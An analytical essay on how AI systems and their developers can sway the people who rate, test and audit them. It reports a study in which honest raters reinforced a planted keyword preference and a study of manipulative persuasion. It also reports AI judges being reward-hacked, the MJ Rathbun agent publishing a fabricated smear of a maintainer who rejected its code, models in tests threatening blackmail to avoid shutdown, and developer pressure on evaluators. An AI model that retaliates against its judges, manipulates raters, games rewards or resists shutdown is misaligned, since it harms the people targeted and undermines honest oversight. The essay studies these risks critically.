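### Fair verdicts that teach the wrong lesson

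Training can go wrong even if raters judge fairly. Suppose a restaurant serves its best dishes on blue plates and its worst on white ones. Diners who score the food honestly will give higher scores to dishes on blue plates, and an owner who looks only at the scores for each colour may conclude that people like blue plates.

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) reproduced this mistake in RLHF. The model in training writes the answers that raters compare, and the raters record which answer they prefer but not why. If the model's better answers happen to share an irrelevant feature, the reward model can learn to score that feature highly as well as quality.

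Researchers deliberately built a model that, when a prompt contained a common phrase, gave either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poorer one that did not. They collected four answers to each of 5,120 prompts and had another model, GPT-4.1, rank them for helpfulness and harmlessness. The best and worst of each four became a training pair. In 41% of pairs, the higher-ranked answer mentioned "AI" and the other did not, while the reverse happened in 0.12%. A survey of human raters under the same rules gave 36% and 1.3%, so the pattern did not depend on using an AI judge.

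Given pairs of answers with similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the version without the keyword "AI" 79% of the time. Yet the reward model trained on its rankings scored the version *with* "AI" higher in 77% of comparable pairs. Its scores averaged 5.84 with the keyword and 5.23 without it. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap predicts that a judge would choose the keyword version about 65% of the time.

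Further training on these preferences raised the share of answers with the keyword from 19% to nearly 100%. A gentler method, in which the system writes several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, raised it from 20% to 60% with sixteen answers. Hahm and colleagues found that this method also increased nine more harmful features, including promotion of particular brands, sexist claims and statements favouring the model's own preservation.

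Replacing the reward model with an independent one did not solve the problem. Four outside reward models, none of which favoured the keyword by itself, still picked the answers containing it because those answers were better. When the researchers removed the difference in quality, the keyword stopped spreading. Even a slight difference raised the keyword's share from 11% to 33% under the gentler method.

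The tainted data also affected ordinary models that had no such link between keyword and quality. After training on it, one model used the keyword in 21% of answers, up from 10%, and another in 15%, up from 11%. The effects were much smaller than in the model built for the purpose, but they show that the fault can spread to other models through the dataset.

Hahm and colleagues leave open whether any of this arises in normal training. Nothing in their experiment changed the raters' state of mind, and the raters' verdicts on quality were sound, so the result is not a case of a model manipulating its raters. In the terms of the earlier model, the influence gain was zero. The experiment shows that protecting raters from pressure would not be enough to make their verdicts safe to train on. It also suggests how someone with access to a model's early training could plant a preference that honest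 raters would then strengthen.

### How far models can move people's judgements

The training experiments used fairly small models, and those from 2024 are old for this field. More recent work has measured how far a stronger model can shift people's opinions, usually by giving the model that goal directly instead of relying on training to produce it.

In Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants stated their view on a question of public policy, finance or health on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then discussed it with the model for at least five exchanges, while others read information cards. Afterwards, everyone restated their view and decided whether to act on it, including with money.

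The model had a hidden goal of moving the person towards one side. In one version it had instructions to use particular manipulative techniques. In the other it had only the goal, with instructions not to invent facts or deceive. The cards were also one-sided, so both sources in the comparison were biased.

Akbulut and colleagues found that the model could change people's beliefs and behaviour, but that results differed between subjects and between countries. How often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how much people changed. A developer who counts guilt-tripping phrases in transcripts may therefore learn little about whether those phrases influenced anyone.

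Their measure of success counts legitimate persuasion as well as manipulation, and other experiments suggest that legitimate persuasion can be powerful. Akbulut and colleagues cite large trials by Hackenburg and colleagues in which the amount of factual material in a model's messages mattered more than the model's size or how well it tailored the messages to the person. Lin and colleagues likewise found that models persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence. In other trials, models were more persuasive than people who were paid to persuade.

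This complicates efforts to protect raters, who should respond to accurate facts but may be unable to tell them from invented ones in a short conversation. The participants were also forming opinions about the world, whereas a rater scores the model itself. None of these results shows how many points a persuasive model could add to its own rating.

Some evidence suggests that raters' preferences are less settled than the training process assumes. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested people for *choice blindness*, the failure to notice that someone has switched your choice. After people compared pieces of unfamiliar text, Wu secretly swapped some of their preferences, and they missed 91% of the swaps.

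Their original choices may still have meant something, since a person can choose for a good reason and then forget it, particularly if she has no stake in the text. But asking raters to confirm their verdicts afterwards looks like a poor safeguard if most would also confirm the opposite verdict.

Wu also simulated the effect of bad labels on a reward model. With 50% corruption, using the reward model to select answers worked no better than choosing at random, even though the model's own scores kept rising. If corruption means reversing labels, the failure to beat random choice follows from arithmetic, because reversing a share c of the labels multiplies the average signal by 1 − 2c, which is zero when c is one half.

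### AI judges have different weaknesses

Replacing people with AI judges removes fatigue and vanity, but it brings other problems. Wu tested fifteen language models on the same kind of swap. They missed almost none of the swaps while their earlier reasoning was in view, but more than half once it was removed, which suggests that they had been matching text. Under explicit social pressure, nearly all the models went along with the switched choice.

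AI judges can also fail badly as a source of reward. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small models against AI judges and had a stronger model check the results. With simple judges, scores from the training judge rose while the stronger model's scores eventually fell, which exposed the problem. With judges that reasoned before scoring, the stronger model's scores rose too, but inspection showed that the best-scoring models had found a kind of output that won high marks without doing what the user had asked. One of them, with only 8 billion parameters, beat a much stronger Google model in about 90% of comparisons on a popular creative-writing test judged by a third AI model.

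A person who had asked for a story would probably have noticed that she hadn't received one. Wen's evaluators were fooled by plausible arguments and tidy-looking code, but these judges were fooled by something few human readers would accept. Human raters differ from one another, so a trick that works on one may fail on the next. Copies of a single AI judge share a weakness, and in this experiment other, stronger judges had it too.

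## An AI agent's public attack on a maintainer who rejected its code

The models in those experiments could influence their judges only through the work they submitted. An agent with internet access can also write about its judges in public, and in February 2026 one published an attack on a volunteer maintainer who had rejected its code.

Scott Shambaugh is a maintainer of matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. People download it about 130 million times a month. *Maintainers* are adjudicators because they decide which changes go into a shared piece of software. Shambaugh (2026) explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that AI coding tools had brought open-source projects a surge of poor contributions. Matplotlib therefore required a human to take responsibility for any new code and show that they understood it.

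The agent went by MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, software released a couple of weeks earlier that lets people give a language model a personality and leave it to work across the internet with little supervision. On 10 February it proposed replacing one function with a faster equivalent. Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, a saved copy of the request, gives time savings of 24% or 36%, depending on the case.

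Shambaugh closed the request because the task was "intended for human contributors". He had found the improvement himself, and he says he spent longer describing and measuring it than he would have spent making the change. The project keeps such tasks for beginners, who learn from them and may stay with the project.

### The attack and the apology

The agent then searched Shambaugh's contribution history, looked for personal information about him elsewhere online, and published a post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The post accused him of prejudice, insecurity, and protecting a "little fiefdom". Shambaugh says that some of the details it presented as fact were invented. The agent also linked to the post under the closed request, with a comment reproduced in Willison (2026): "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib."

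The agent mainly accused Shambaugh of hypocrisy, because the project had accepted an earlier 25% speed-up from him but gave the agent's 36% speed-up no technical review. But the 36% figure came from the benchmarks in the task description. Shambaugh had measured it himself, for a fix he had already described, and the agent cited it as proof that its contribution had merit.

In a second post, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), the agent put its attack under the heading "Counterattack" and listed "Research is weaponizable" among the lessons learned. It planned to watch whether Shambaugh responded and to consider appealing to the other maintainers.

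About a day after the attack, following public discussion of the closed request, the agent apologised. Mossdorf's *WTF* quotes it as writing "I crossed a line" and promising to focus on the work, not on people. The attack stayed online, and the agent kept submitting code to other projects.

### The operator's account

Six days after the attack, the person running the agent came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. According to the operator's account, which Shambaugh published, the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched it between models from several companies. Its instructions were to find and fix bugs in scientific software, answer comments, and blog frequently about its work so the operator could follow along. When it reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond,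 dont ask me".

An agent with these instructions was already posting regularly to its own website, and no one checked its drafts. It could attack someone without any new abilities, by writing its next post about them.

The operator also released the agent's SOUL.md, the file that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instructions "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", as well as one not to be an asshole. It didn't mention retaliation or contain the elaborate tricks people use to get round a model's safety training. OpenClaw agents can rewrite this file, and the operator did not know when the lines about not standing down and free speech had appeared or changed.

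It is still uncertain how far the agent acted alone. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but wrote in the same passage, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The statements before and after that one are denials, so the operator probably left out a "not". Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent.

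Shambaugh's best technical evidence is the account's activity record. He says the account worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours in. This makes a human impostor unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence that the operator didn't steer the agent, because one short message at the right moment would leave the same pattern. Willison similarly argues that an OpenClaw agent might well publish such an attack unprompted, but that its owner could also easily prompt it to.

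The other evidence is mixed. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which doesn't fit an operator who wanted to cause trouble. But the operator is anonymous, had reason to play down their part, and never explained why they left the agent running for six days after the attack. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted* (2026) reports that the operator has deleted the virtual machine and the server, so better evidence may never appear.

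Shambaugh's estimate of 75% seems reasonable, but it is one person's estimate, and he was the target of the attack. Even if he is right, the operator had chosen to let the agent publish without review.

### Reputation as a threat

The agent's argument that a project should judge code on its merits was legitimate, and many programmers would agree with it. Its claims about Shambaugh's insecurity fail the test for proper persuasion, because it could have used them equally well to defend terrible code. The agent's code wasn't terrible, but the maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worth having, so they would have rejected it from a human too.

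The agent therefore applied pressure through the maintainer's reputation, and Dal Bó and colleagues classify smear campaigns as threats. An ordinary threat takes little effort unless the target refuses, but an agent can even carry one out with little effort. By its own account, this agent went from submitting code to publishing the attack within two hours, and its operator claims not to have ordered the post or read it first. The operator's anonymity also kept the expected penalty low.

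The post was badly designed as a threat. The agent made no demand before publishing it, so Shambaugh couldn't have avoided it by giving way, and a punishment already delivered is a weak reason to change one's mind. Any force the post had came from the prospect of further pressure, such as the planned appeal to his colleagues, and from its possible effect on other maintainers who read about it and have an agent's request to review.

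### Why the verdict held

Shambaugh was applying a written Matplotlib policy, so he did not have to defend a personal preference. His colleagues also discussed the change and reached their own technical view. Anyone who doubted the agent's story could read the whole exchange on GitHub, where the project keeps its code.

Shambaugh called himself "a uniquely well-prepared first target". He had experimented with similar tools, and he knew the attack came from an AI agent and not from an obsessive person who might turn up at his door. He had already removed his personal details from data brokers' lists and frozen his credit reports, and he had several free hours that day to write his own account.

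The attack still persuaded some people. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog rather than to his account or the full discussion. Those comments aren't a representative sample of public opinion, but they suggest that people who read only the accusation often believed it. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. It withdrew the article, and its reporter apologised. Shambaugh also worries that employers may one day ask a chatbot about him.

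A maintainer with less support might well have given in. Many small libraries depend on one unpaid person with no written policy and no colleague to consult. That person can accept a harmless-looking change in a minute, but may need a day to answer a public accusation. The pressure would be greater on someone with a secret to protect, or if the record of the dispute were private. Shambaugh believes the same attack would work today "against the right person".

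An outsider doesn't need to know which maintainer would give in to pressure. Suppose that one in fifty would. An agent that presses one maintainer will almost certainly fail, but an operator whose agents press 200 can expect about four successes. Most of the other 196 would be annoyed, and some would write about it, which would make it harder to slip bad code into a project unnoticed. That matters less to an operator who can discard one account and open another.

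### Other agents and other gatekeepers

A few weeks later, an agent called TomWikiAssist came into conflict with Wikipedia's volunteer editors. It too ran on OpenClaw, using Anthropic's model Claude, and it had written several articles, including ones on AI safety. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, editors recognised the writing as AI-generated on 6 March. The agent admitted it was an AI, and an editor blocked it.

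When editors later questioned the agent on its *talk page*, the discussion page attached to its account, it wrote a conduct complaint against one of them, citing Wikipedia's rules on civility, harassment and personal attacks. The editor had called it a "clanker", an insult for robots, and had posted a string of characters meant to make Claude-based systems stop working. The block prevented the agent from filing the complaint formally, so it asked any uninvolved editor to do so. Editors then also removed its access to the talk page, and it kept complaining on a blog and on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

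This is a weaker case of pressure than Shambaugh's. The agent described the block itself as "Fair", according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026), and Wikipedia's rules allow complaints about insults. But a complaint can also threaten a volunteer's standing, and an agent can write in seconds a complaint that people will spend hours assessing. The operator, Bryan Jacobs, told the news site 404 Media that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience, so here, too, the agent may not have acted alone.

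The most serious case is the Mythos 5 incident of July 2026, in which a model used fake accounts to pressure a maintainer. MJ Rathbun, by contrast, attacked under its own name and said publicly what it was doing. Fake accounts hide who is applying the pressure and make one contributor look like several, so the maintainer can't discount the messages as the work of a single machine.

Three cases are too few to show how common this behaviour is. Matias (2026), who studies online communities, was still asking on social media in November whether anyone was collecting examples of harassment by AI agents, and said he expected both accidental and deliberate cases to become more common. The known cases may also be unrepresentative, because the maintainers and editors involved could all resist the pressure or make it public, while a maintainer who merges a change to avoid trouble has little reason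 to tell anyone.

Shambaugh recalls that in simulated tests Anthropic ran in 2025, models tried to avoid being shut down by threatening to reveal extramarital affairs. Anthropic called the scenarios contrived and extremely unlikely.

### Whether it matters that the agent was imitating people

A commenter on Shambaugh's blog objected that he was giving the agent too much credit. The commenter called such systems "simple, reactive mimicry programs" and said the agent had no feelings to hurt. Many programmers have denounced maintainers online after a rejection, and a model trained on that text and instructed to hold strong opinions and not stand down would be likely to produce another denunciation. On this view, the agent wanted nothing, and the episode is evidence about its training text and its operator.

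The objection is probably right about how the post came to exist. Its language of oppression, its lists of lessons learned and the apology are all familiar from human quarrels. But Shambaugh's first post had already answered a similar objection, that OpenClaw agents are merely computers playing characters. He called this "true but irrelevant" and compared the agent to a burglar, since a householder doesn't care whether the intruder is a career criminal or someone trying out the lifestyle. An employer who searches for Shambaugh's name will find the same accusations whatever produced them, so the pressure on the person deciding whether to accept the code is the same.

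Whether an agent is imitating a quarrel or planning to get its code accepted matters a good deal for predicting what it will do next. An agent imitating a quarrel may drop it when the conversation turns, as this one did after a day of criticism and a message from its operator that it "should act more professional". An agent planning to get its code accepted would have less reason to apologise, and would probably have avoided a public row. Limits on what an agent may publish without approval would help in both cases.

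Training could also turn this kind of imitation into a more deliberate habit. There is no sign that MJ Rathbun was learning from maintainers' decisions, so its attack was not feedback tampering. But if a developer rewarded coding agents during training for each change that a project accepted, an accidental outburst that made a tired maintainer give in would earn the same reward as good code.

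## How AI developers can press the people who test and rate their systems

A developer usually has considerable authority over the people who judge its systems, whereas MJ Rathbun had none over the maintainer it attacked. The developer may choose its judges, pay them, and decide what they can see and whether to use them again. It can use any of these powers without threatening or bribing anyone.

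| Adjudicator | Who hires them | Who pays | Who controls access | Who can end the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid raters | Usually a contracting firm | The developer, through the firm | The developer and the firm | The developer or the firm |
| Outside safety testers | The developer invites them | The developer, donors or a government | The developer | The developer or the tester |
| Benchmark and leaderboard operators | Nobody, in most cases | Grants, investors and sometimes developers | The operator controls the test, the developer the model | Either can withdraw |
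| Auditors under the White House Accord | The developer | Probably the developer | The developer | The developer |

A developer can have power over a judge without using it, so this section distinguishes three kinds of case. *Documented pressure* means there is evidence that a developer acted on a judge to change or restrict a verdict. *Financial dependence* means the judge stands to lose money by displeasing the developer, but there is no proof that this has affected a verdict. *Suspicion* covers cases with weaker evidence than either of these.

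### Raters at contracting firms

Raters have the least protection. Google, for example, has used the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic to supply people who rate answers from its Gemini models. GlobalLogic or one of its subcontractors employs them, so a rater who objects to an instruction may have to complain to a firm that depends on Google's business.

In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that raters doing this work could no longer skip questions they lacked the expertise to judge, for instance in coding or mathematics. New guidelines told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note saying that they lacked the knowledge. Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format. That is true, but a rater who can judge only the style of a medical answer will reward good style whether or not the answer is correct.

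Time limits have a similar effect. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that raters working on Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, had as little as three minutes for some tasks. Wen's reading evaluators, who approved so many wrong answers, also had a three-minute limit.

Raters also have little job security. In September 2025, WIRED reported that GlobalLogic had laid off more than 200 people working on Google's AI products during a dispute over pay and conditions. Some workers said it was retaliating against those who had complained. Google said GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were responsible for employment conditions. WIRED also saw documents suggesting that GlobalLogic was using raters' work to train an AI system that could replace them.

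The instructions and deadlines are well documented, but they make verdicts worse without making them more favourable to Google. Retaliation is only suspected, and it would have been for complaints about working conditions, not for low scores given to Gemini. None of these reports describes a developer telling raters to favour its model.

A developer might not want to press the people whose ratings it uses in training, because it needs those ratings to find out which answers are better and would learn nothing from raters it had bullied into praising everything. Its interest changes when it uses ratings to justify a release or advertise a win over a competitor. Even in training, a manager at the contracting firm may care more about meeting a quota than about accuracy, and the raters will notice which of the two the firm checks.

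### Time and access for safety testers

Outside safety testers look for dangerous abilities and behaviour, such as skill at hacking or attempts to evade monitoring. They are usually specialists with reputations to protect, which makes them harder to pressure than raters. But they can test a model only if the developer gives them access to it.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups only days to assess new models, compared with months for earlier ones. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, said it had tested OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time and with only simple agent software.

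A short deadline is weak evidence of pressure, because it doesn't require the tester to reach a particular conclusion and competition is enough to explain the hurry. It does favour the developer, since a tester with three days will find fewer faults than one with three months. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them, so the problem may also be growing.

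Depth of access matters as much as time. A tester who can only send questions to a finished model learns only how it answers them. They need internal records to judge whether training rewarded bad behaviour or whether the company's monitors would catch it. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks from its own models, Anthropic supplied internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR tried to mark each conclusion that relied on this private evidence, so readers could see which ones they had to take on METR's word.

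Access has since deepened. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access", and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors employee-level access. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four of them: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Each assessment has a defined scope, and OpenAI grants only the access it needs. METR, for example, sets its own priorities in looking for misbehaviour, but its first phase covers only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo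 has six people inside the company for four months, studying whether models could covertly work against their developers.

A narrow scope can be set in good faith. Six people can't examine everything in four months, and the largest training run is a sensible place to start. But readers may mistake a favourable report on one run for a favourable report on the company.

Goodfire's position is more awkward. It studies the internal workings of models, and its main audience in this project is OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. A possible sale that large would give an assessor's owners far more to lose than any fee would. Goodfire's reported refusal counts against the suspicion that it would do anything for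 OpenAI's money, but the commercial tie should still be disclosed.

### Who decides what testers publish

Finding a serious fault does little for the public if the developer can keep it out of the tester's report. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed editorial independence days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

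According to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control on 5 October, though Anthropic's talks with some reviewers seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods, findings and publications. It reserves the right to check and approve reports by new evaluators until they know its models better. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports, but said it usually removed secret details and let reviewers say when the cuts were large.

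This is documented pressure over the terms of publication. The account of the negotiations rests on anonymous sources, but Anthropic confirmed the sign-off right. No public evidence shows that either company used such a right to suppress a particular finding. Secondary accounts of the contracts conflict. Stan writes that one contract seen by Reuters lets reviewers publish confidential details without the company's consent, whereas Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) describes contracts that forbid this, which would be more usual.

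An August 2026 investigation by METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, examined unauthorised actions that OpenAI's agents had taken against Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and reviewed more than a thousand records of the agents' activity. Radar Digital reports that OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and that they changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after the company commented. They said they had left out nothing else relevant to their conclusions, apart from exclusions that the report identified, and they praised the access they had received.

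OpenAI's influence on that report is documented, but it is hard to say whether it amounted to pressure. A developer can legitimately change a report's emphasis by pointing out a mistake. A change of tone is more worrying, because a calmer tone would benefit the developer whether or not the finding was correct.

The developers have serious reasons for wanting some control. Anthropic says that some of the information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Reuters' sources said the companies also feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. Proposals under discussion included having company employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once.

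These precautions have drawbacks. An employee may speak less freely to an evaluator when a colleague is watching. If a ban on working at two companies applied to whole evaluation firms and not just to individuals, it could also leave a small firm more dependent on one company. Another of Reuters' sources pointed out that the information an evaluator needs to judge the risk can include what a company regards as a crucial secret, which leads to arguments and redactions.

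Apollo's terms with OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, are a reasonable attempt at compromise. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions. It can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

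Under the last provision, OpenAI can withhold a fact but can't hide that it has done so. The provision works only if readers treat a refusal as a warning. It also gives little protection to an employee who knows about a problem that left no written record.

Testers would be less rushed if they did some of their work well before a launch. METR argued in January 2025 that testing should start earlier because companies use models internally before release, and the models can already be dangerous then. Apollo and METR are now looking at training and internal use at OpenAI. This reduces the conflict with the release date, but a finding that called for stopping a training run could cost the developer even more than a late launch.

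### Money for testers

METR shows that an evaluator can be financially independent of AI developers but still depend on them for access. It has said that it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. An evaluator with that much funding committed can afford to lose a client, but it still can't examine the next model without the developer's permission.

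Other evaluators do take developers' money. The Next Web reported, in an earlier article that Stan links to, that Anthropic was paying its first embedded evaluator, Accenture's AI arm Faculty, and that Anthropic said in its own announcement that this was not how it should work. The payments create financial dependence but don't prove pressure, and Anthropic deserves credit for admitting the problem. Accenture is also a large firm with many other customers, so it may depend less on Anthropic's fee than a small specialist would.

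Donations also raise suspicions. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Such ties might lead an evaluator to overestimate danger, which is a reason to check its methods, but they aren't evidence that a developer or donor has pressured it.

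### FrontierMath and its undisclosed funder

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test questions used to compare AI systems. Even when the answers are objective, people have to write the questions, keep them secret and decide which results to report. Critics of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, complained that contributors and readers hadn't known about an AI developer's role in it.

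OpenAI announced on 20 December 2024 that o3 had solved about 25% of the FrontierMath problems, compared with around 2% for earlier models. On the same day, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. In January 2025 someone complained in a LessWrong post that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't been told about the funding. Epoch then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and had access to the problem statements and all the solutions except those for a *holdout set* of 50 problems, which Epoch would keep to itself.

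Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement. He admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

OpenAI's restriction on what Epoch could say is documented, but there is no proof that OpenAI pressed Epoch over a score or broke the verbal agreement. The benchmark results therefore count as a case of financial dependence. OpenAI could have benefited from access to the solutions without training on them, for instance by using them to choose between versions of a model, but this is a suspicion.

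Epoch's later conduct is some evidence that the money didn't buy a favourable verdict. When it tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it reported a score of around 10%, far below OpenAI's figure. An evaluator controlled by its funder would probably not have published the lower score. The gap doesn't show that OpenAI's figure was false, since OpenAI had tested a different version of the model with more computing power, and Epoch had used an updated set of problems.

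### Choosing the best of many scores

Chatbot Arena, whose votes Wen and colleagues used as a reward, ranks models by visitors' choices between anonymous answers. No developer employs these voters or knows which of them will judge its model, but a developer can still gain an advantage by controlling which results become public.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that the Arena's operator, LMArena, let some developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the result they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. The researchers also entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, showing how much scores can vary by luck.

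Suppose a developer enters 27 equally good versions, and chance moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest score will be about 20 points above that version's true level. On the Arena's scale, a 20-point lead corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. This advantage is small, but it could decide the order at the top of a crowded table. If the versions also differ in quality or style, the developer gains more and learns what voters like.

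Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with openly available weights had together received 29.7%. When the researchers added Arena data to a model's training, its win rate on a related automated test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They also found that the operator had quietly retired 205 models from active comparison while officially listing only 47 as retired.

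LMArena replied that the paper contained factual errors and misleading claims. It said it had openly described its policy on testing unreleased models. Any developer could submit more of them, it said, and the process wasn't unfair to one company just because another chose to run more tests. It saw no point in publishing scores for models that the public couldn't use. It also objected that the large gain from Arena data was measured by a separate automated test, not by the Arena's own votes.

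The last objection is correct, and it limits what the 112% relative gain can prove. The reply about equal opportunity is weaker, because a small laboratory may not be able to build 27 versions of a model, and readers of the table couldn't know how many attempts each score had taken. The researchers proposed a ban on withdrawing scores, a public limit on private versions, and fairer allocation of comparisons. Several of them worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised, so they had an interest too, though that doesn't change the arithmetic.

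Private testing doesn't put pressure on voters, because it doesn't change how anyone votes. Meta came closer to pressuring voters in April 2025, when it advertised a high Arena ranking for a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation. The version it released to the public ranked much lower. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and LMArena changed its own rules. The tuning is documented, but it is harder to establish whether voters were responding to better conversation or only to charm.

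LMArena has since become a company that sells evaluation services to AI developers, so it depends financially on some of the businesses it ranks. But nothing in the 2025 dispute proves that a customer has bought a better ranking.

### Auditors under the White House Accord

An auditor has a broader job than a tester, because it judges both how a company's models behave and whether its safety controls work. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, gives auditors a formal role. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an "independent external auditor or evaluator", and an independent board committee to receive the reports and see that the company fixes the problems.

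The Accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the White House said that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic would each hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

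The companies choose their own auditors and will presumably pay them, since the published commitments provide no other source of money. OpenAI says its agreements with the four assessors are part of fulfilling the Accord, and Anthropic mentions the Accord in announcing its work with METR. Those assessors have very different business models, and the Accord allows either an auditor or an evaluator.

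Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the agreement has a large gap because it doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could satisfy the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. She gives the example of an evaluator who helped design the controls under review and agrees to examine only a narrow part of them. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements, but her description of the gap is accurate.

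An auditor can be under pressure even if nobody makes an improper offer. Suppose an auditor would earn 10 million over the next five years by keeping a developer's contract, and a harsh report would lower the chance of keeping it from 90% to 60%. The report then costs the auditor 3 million in expected income. In the earlier model of bribery, detection could deter both sides, but here there is no secret payment to detect. The SEC's rule against improper influence wouldn't help either, because it protects the auditors of a company's accounts, not the people who assess its AI safety controls.

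No auditor has yet reported being pressured under the Accord, but the deadline for hiring one hasn't passed. For now, the concern is that the arrangement makes auditors financially dependent on the companies that hire them. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the government announced no means of enforcing the commitments. A company that dismissed a critical auditor would risk embarrassment but would apparently face no penalty under the Accord.

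Government testers would avoid the problem of fees, but their superiors could put pressure on them. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the US government's AI testing centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. This has raised concerns that political influence could compromise the centre's independence. No verdict is known to have been altered, and any pressure would come from the government rather than from a developer.

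### Proposed rules for independence

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks companies that sign its safety chapter to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models. A company is exempt if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched in good time and found nobody suitable. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined.

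*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) discusses researchers who test AI systems without a company's invitation. It calls for standard reports of flaws, company programmes for accepting them, and *safe harbours*, which are promises not to sue or ban people who test a system in good faith. Safe harbours would weaken a developer's power to cut off testers by closing their accounts, but they wouldn't give testers access to training records.

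*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for invited auditors, ranging from an audit over a limited period to continuous verification that could withstand an attempt by the company to deceive the auditor. Readers who knew an audit's level would be less likely to mistake a brief inspection for a thorough one, which is a risk with the reports due under the Accord.

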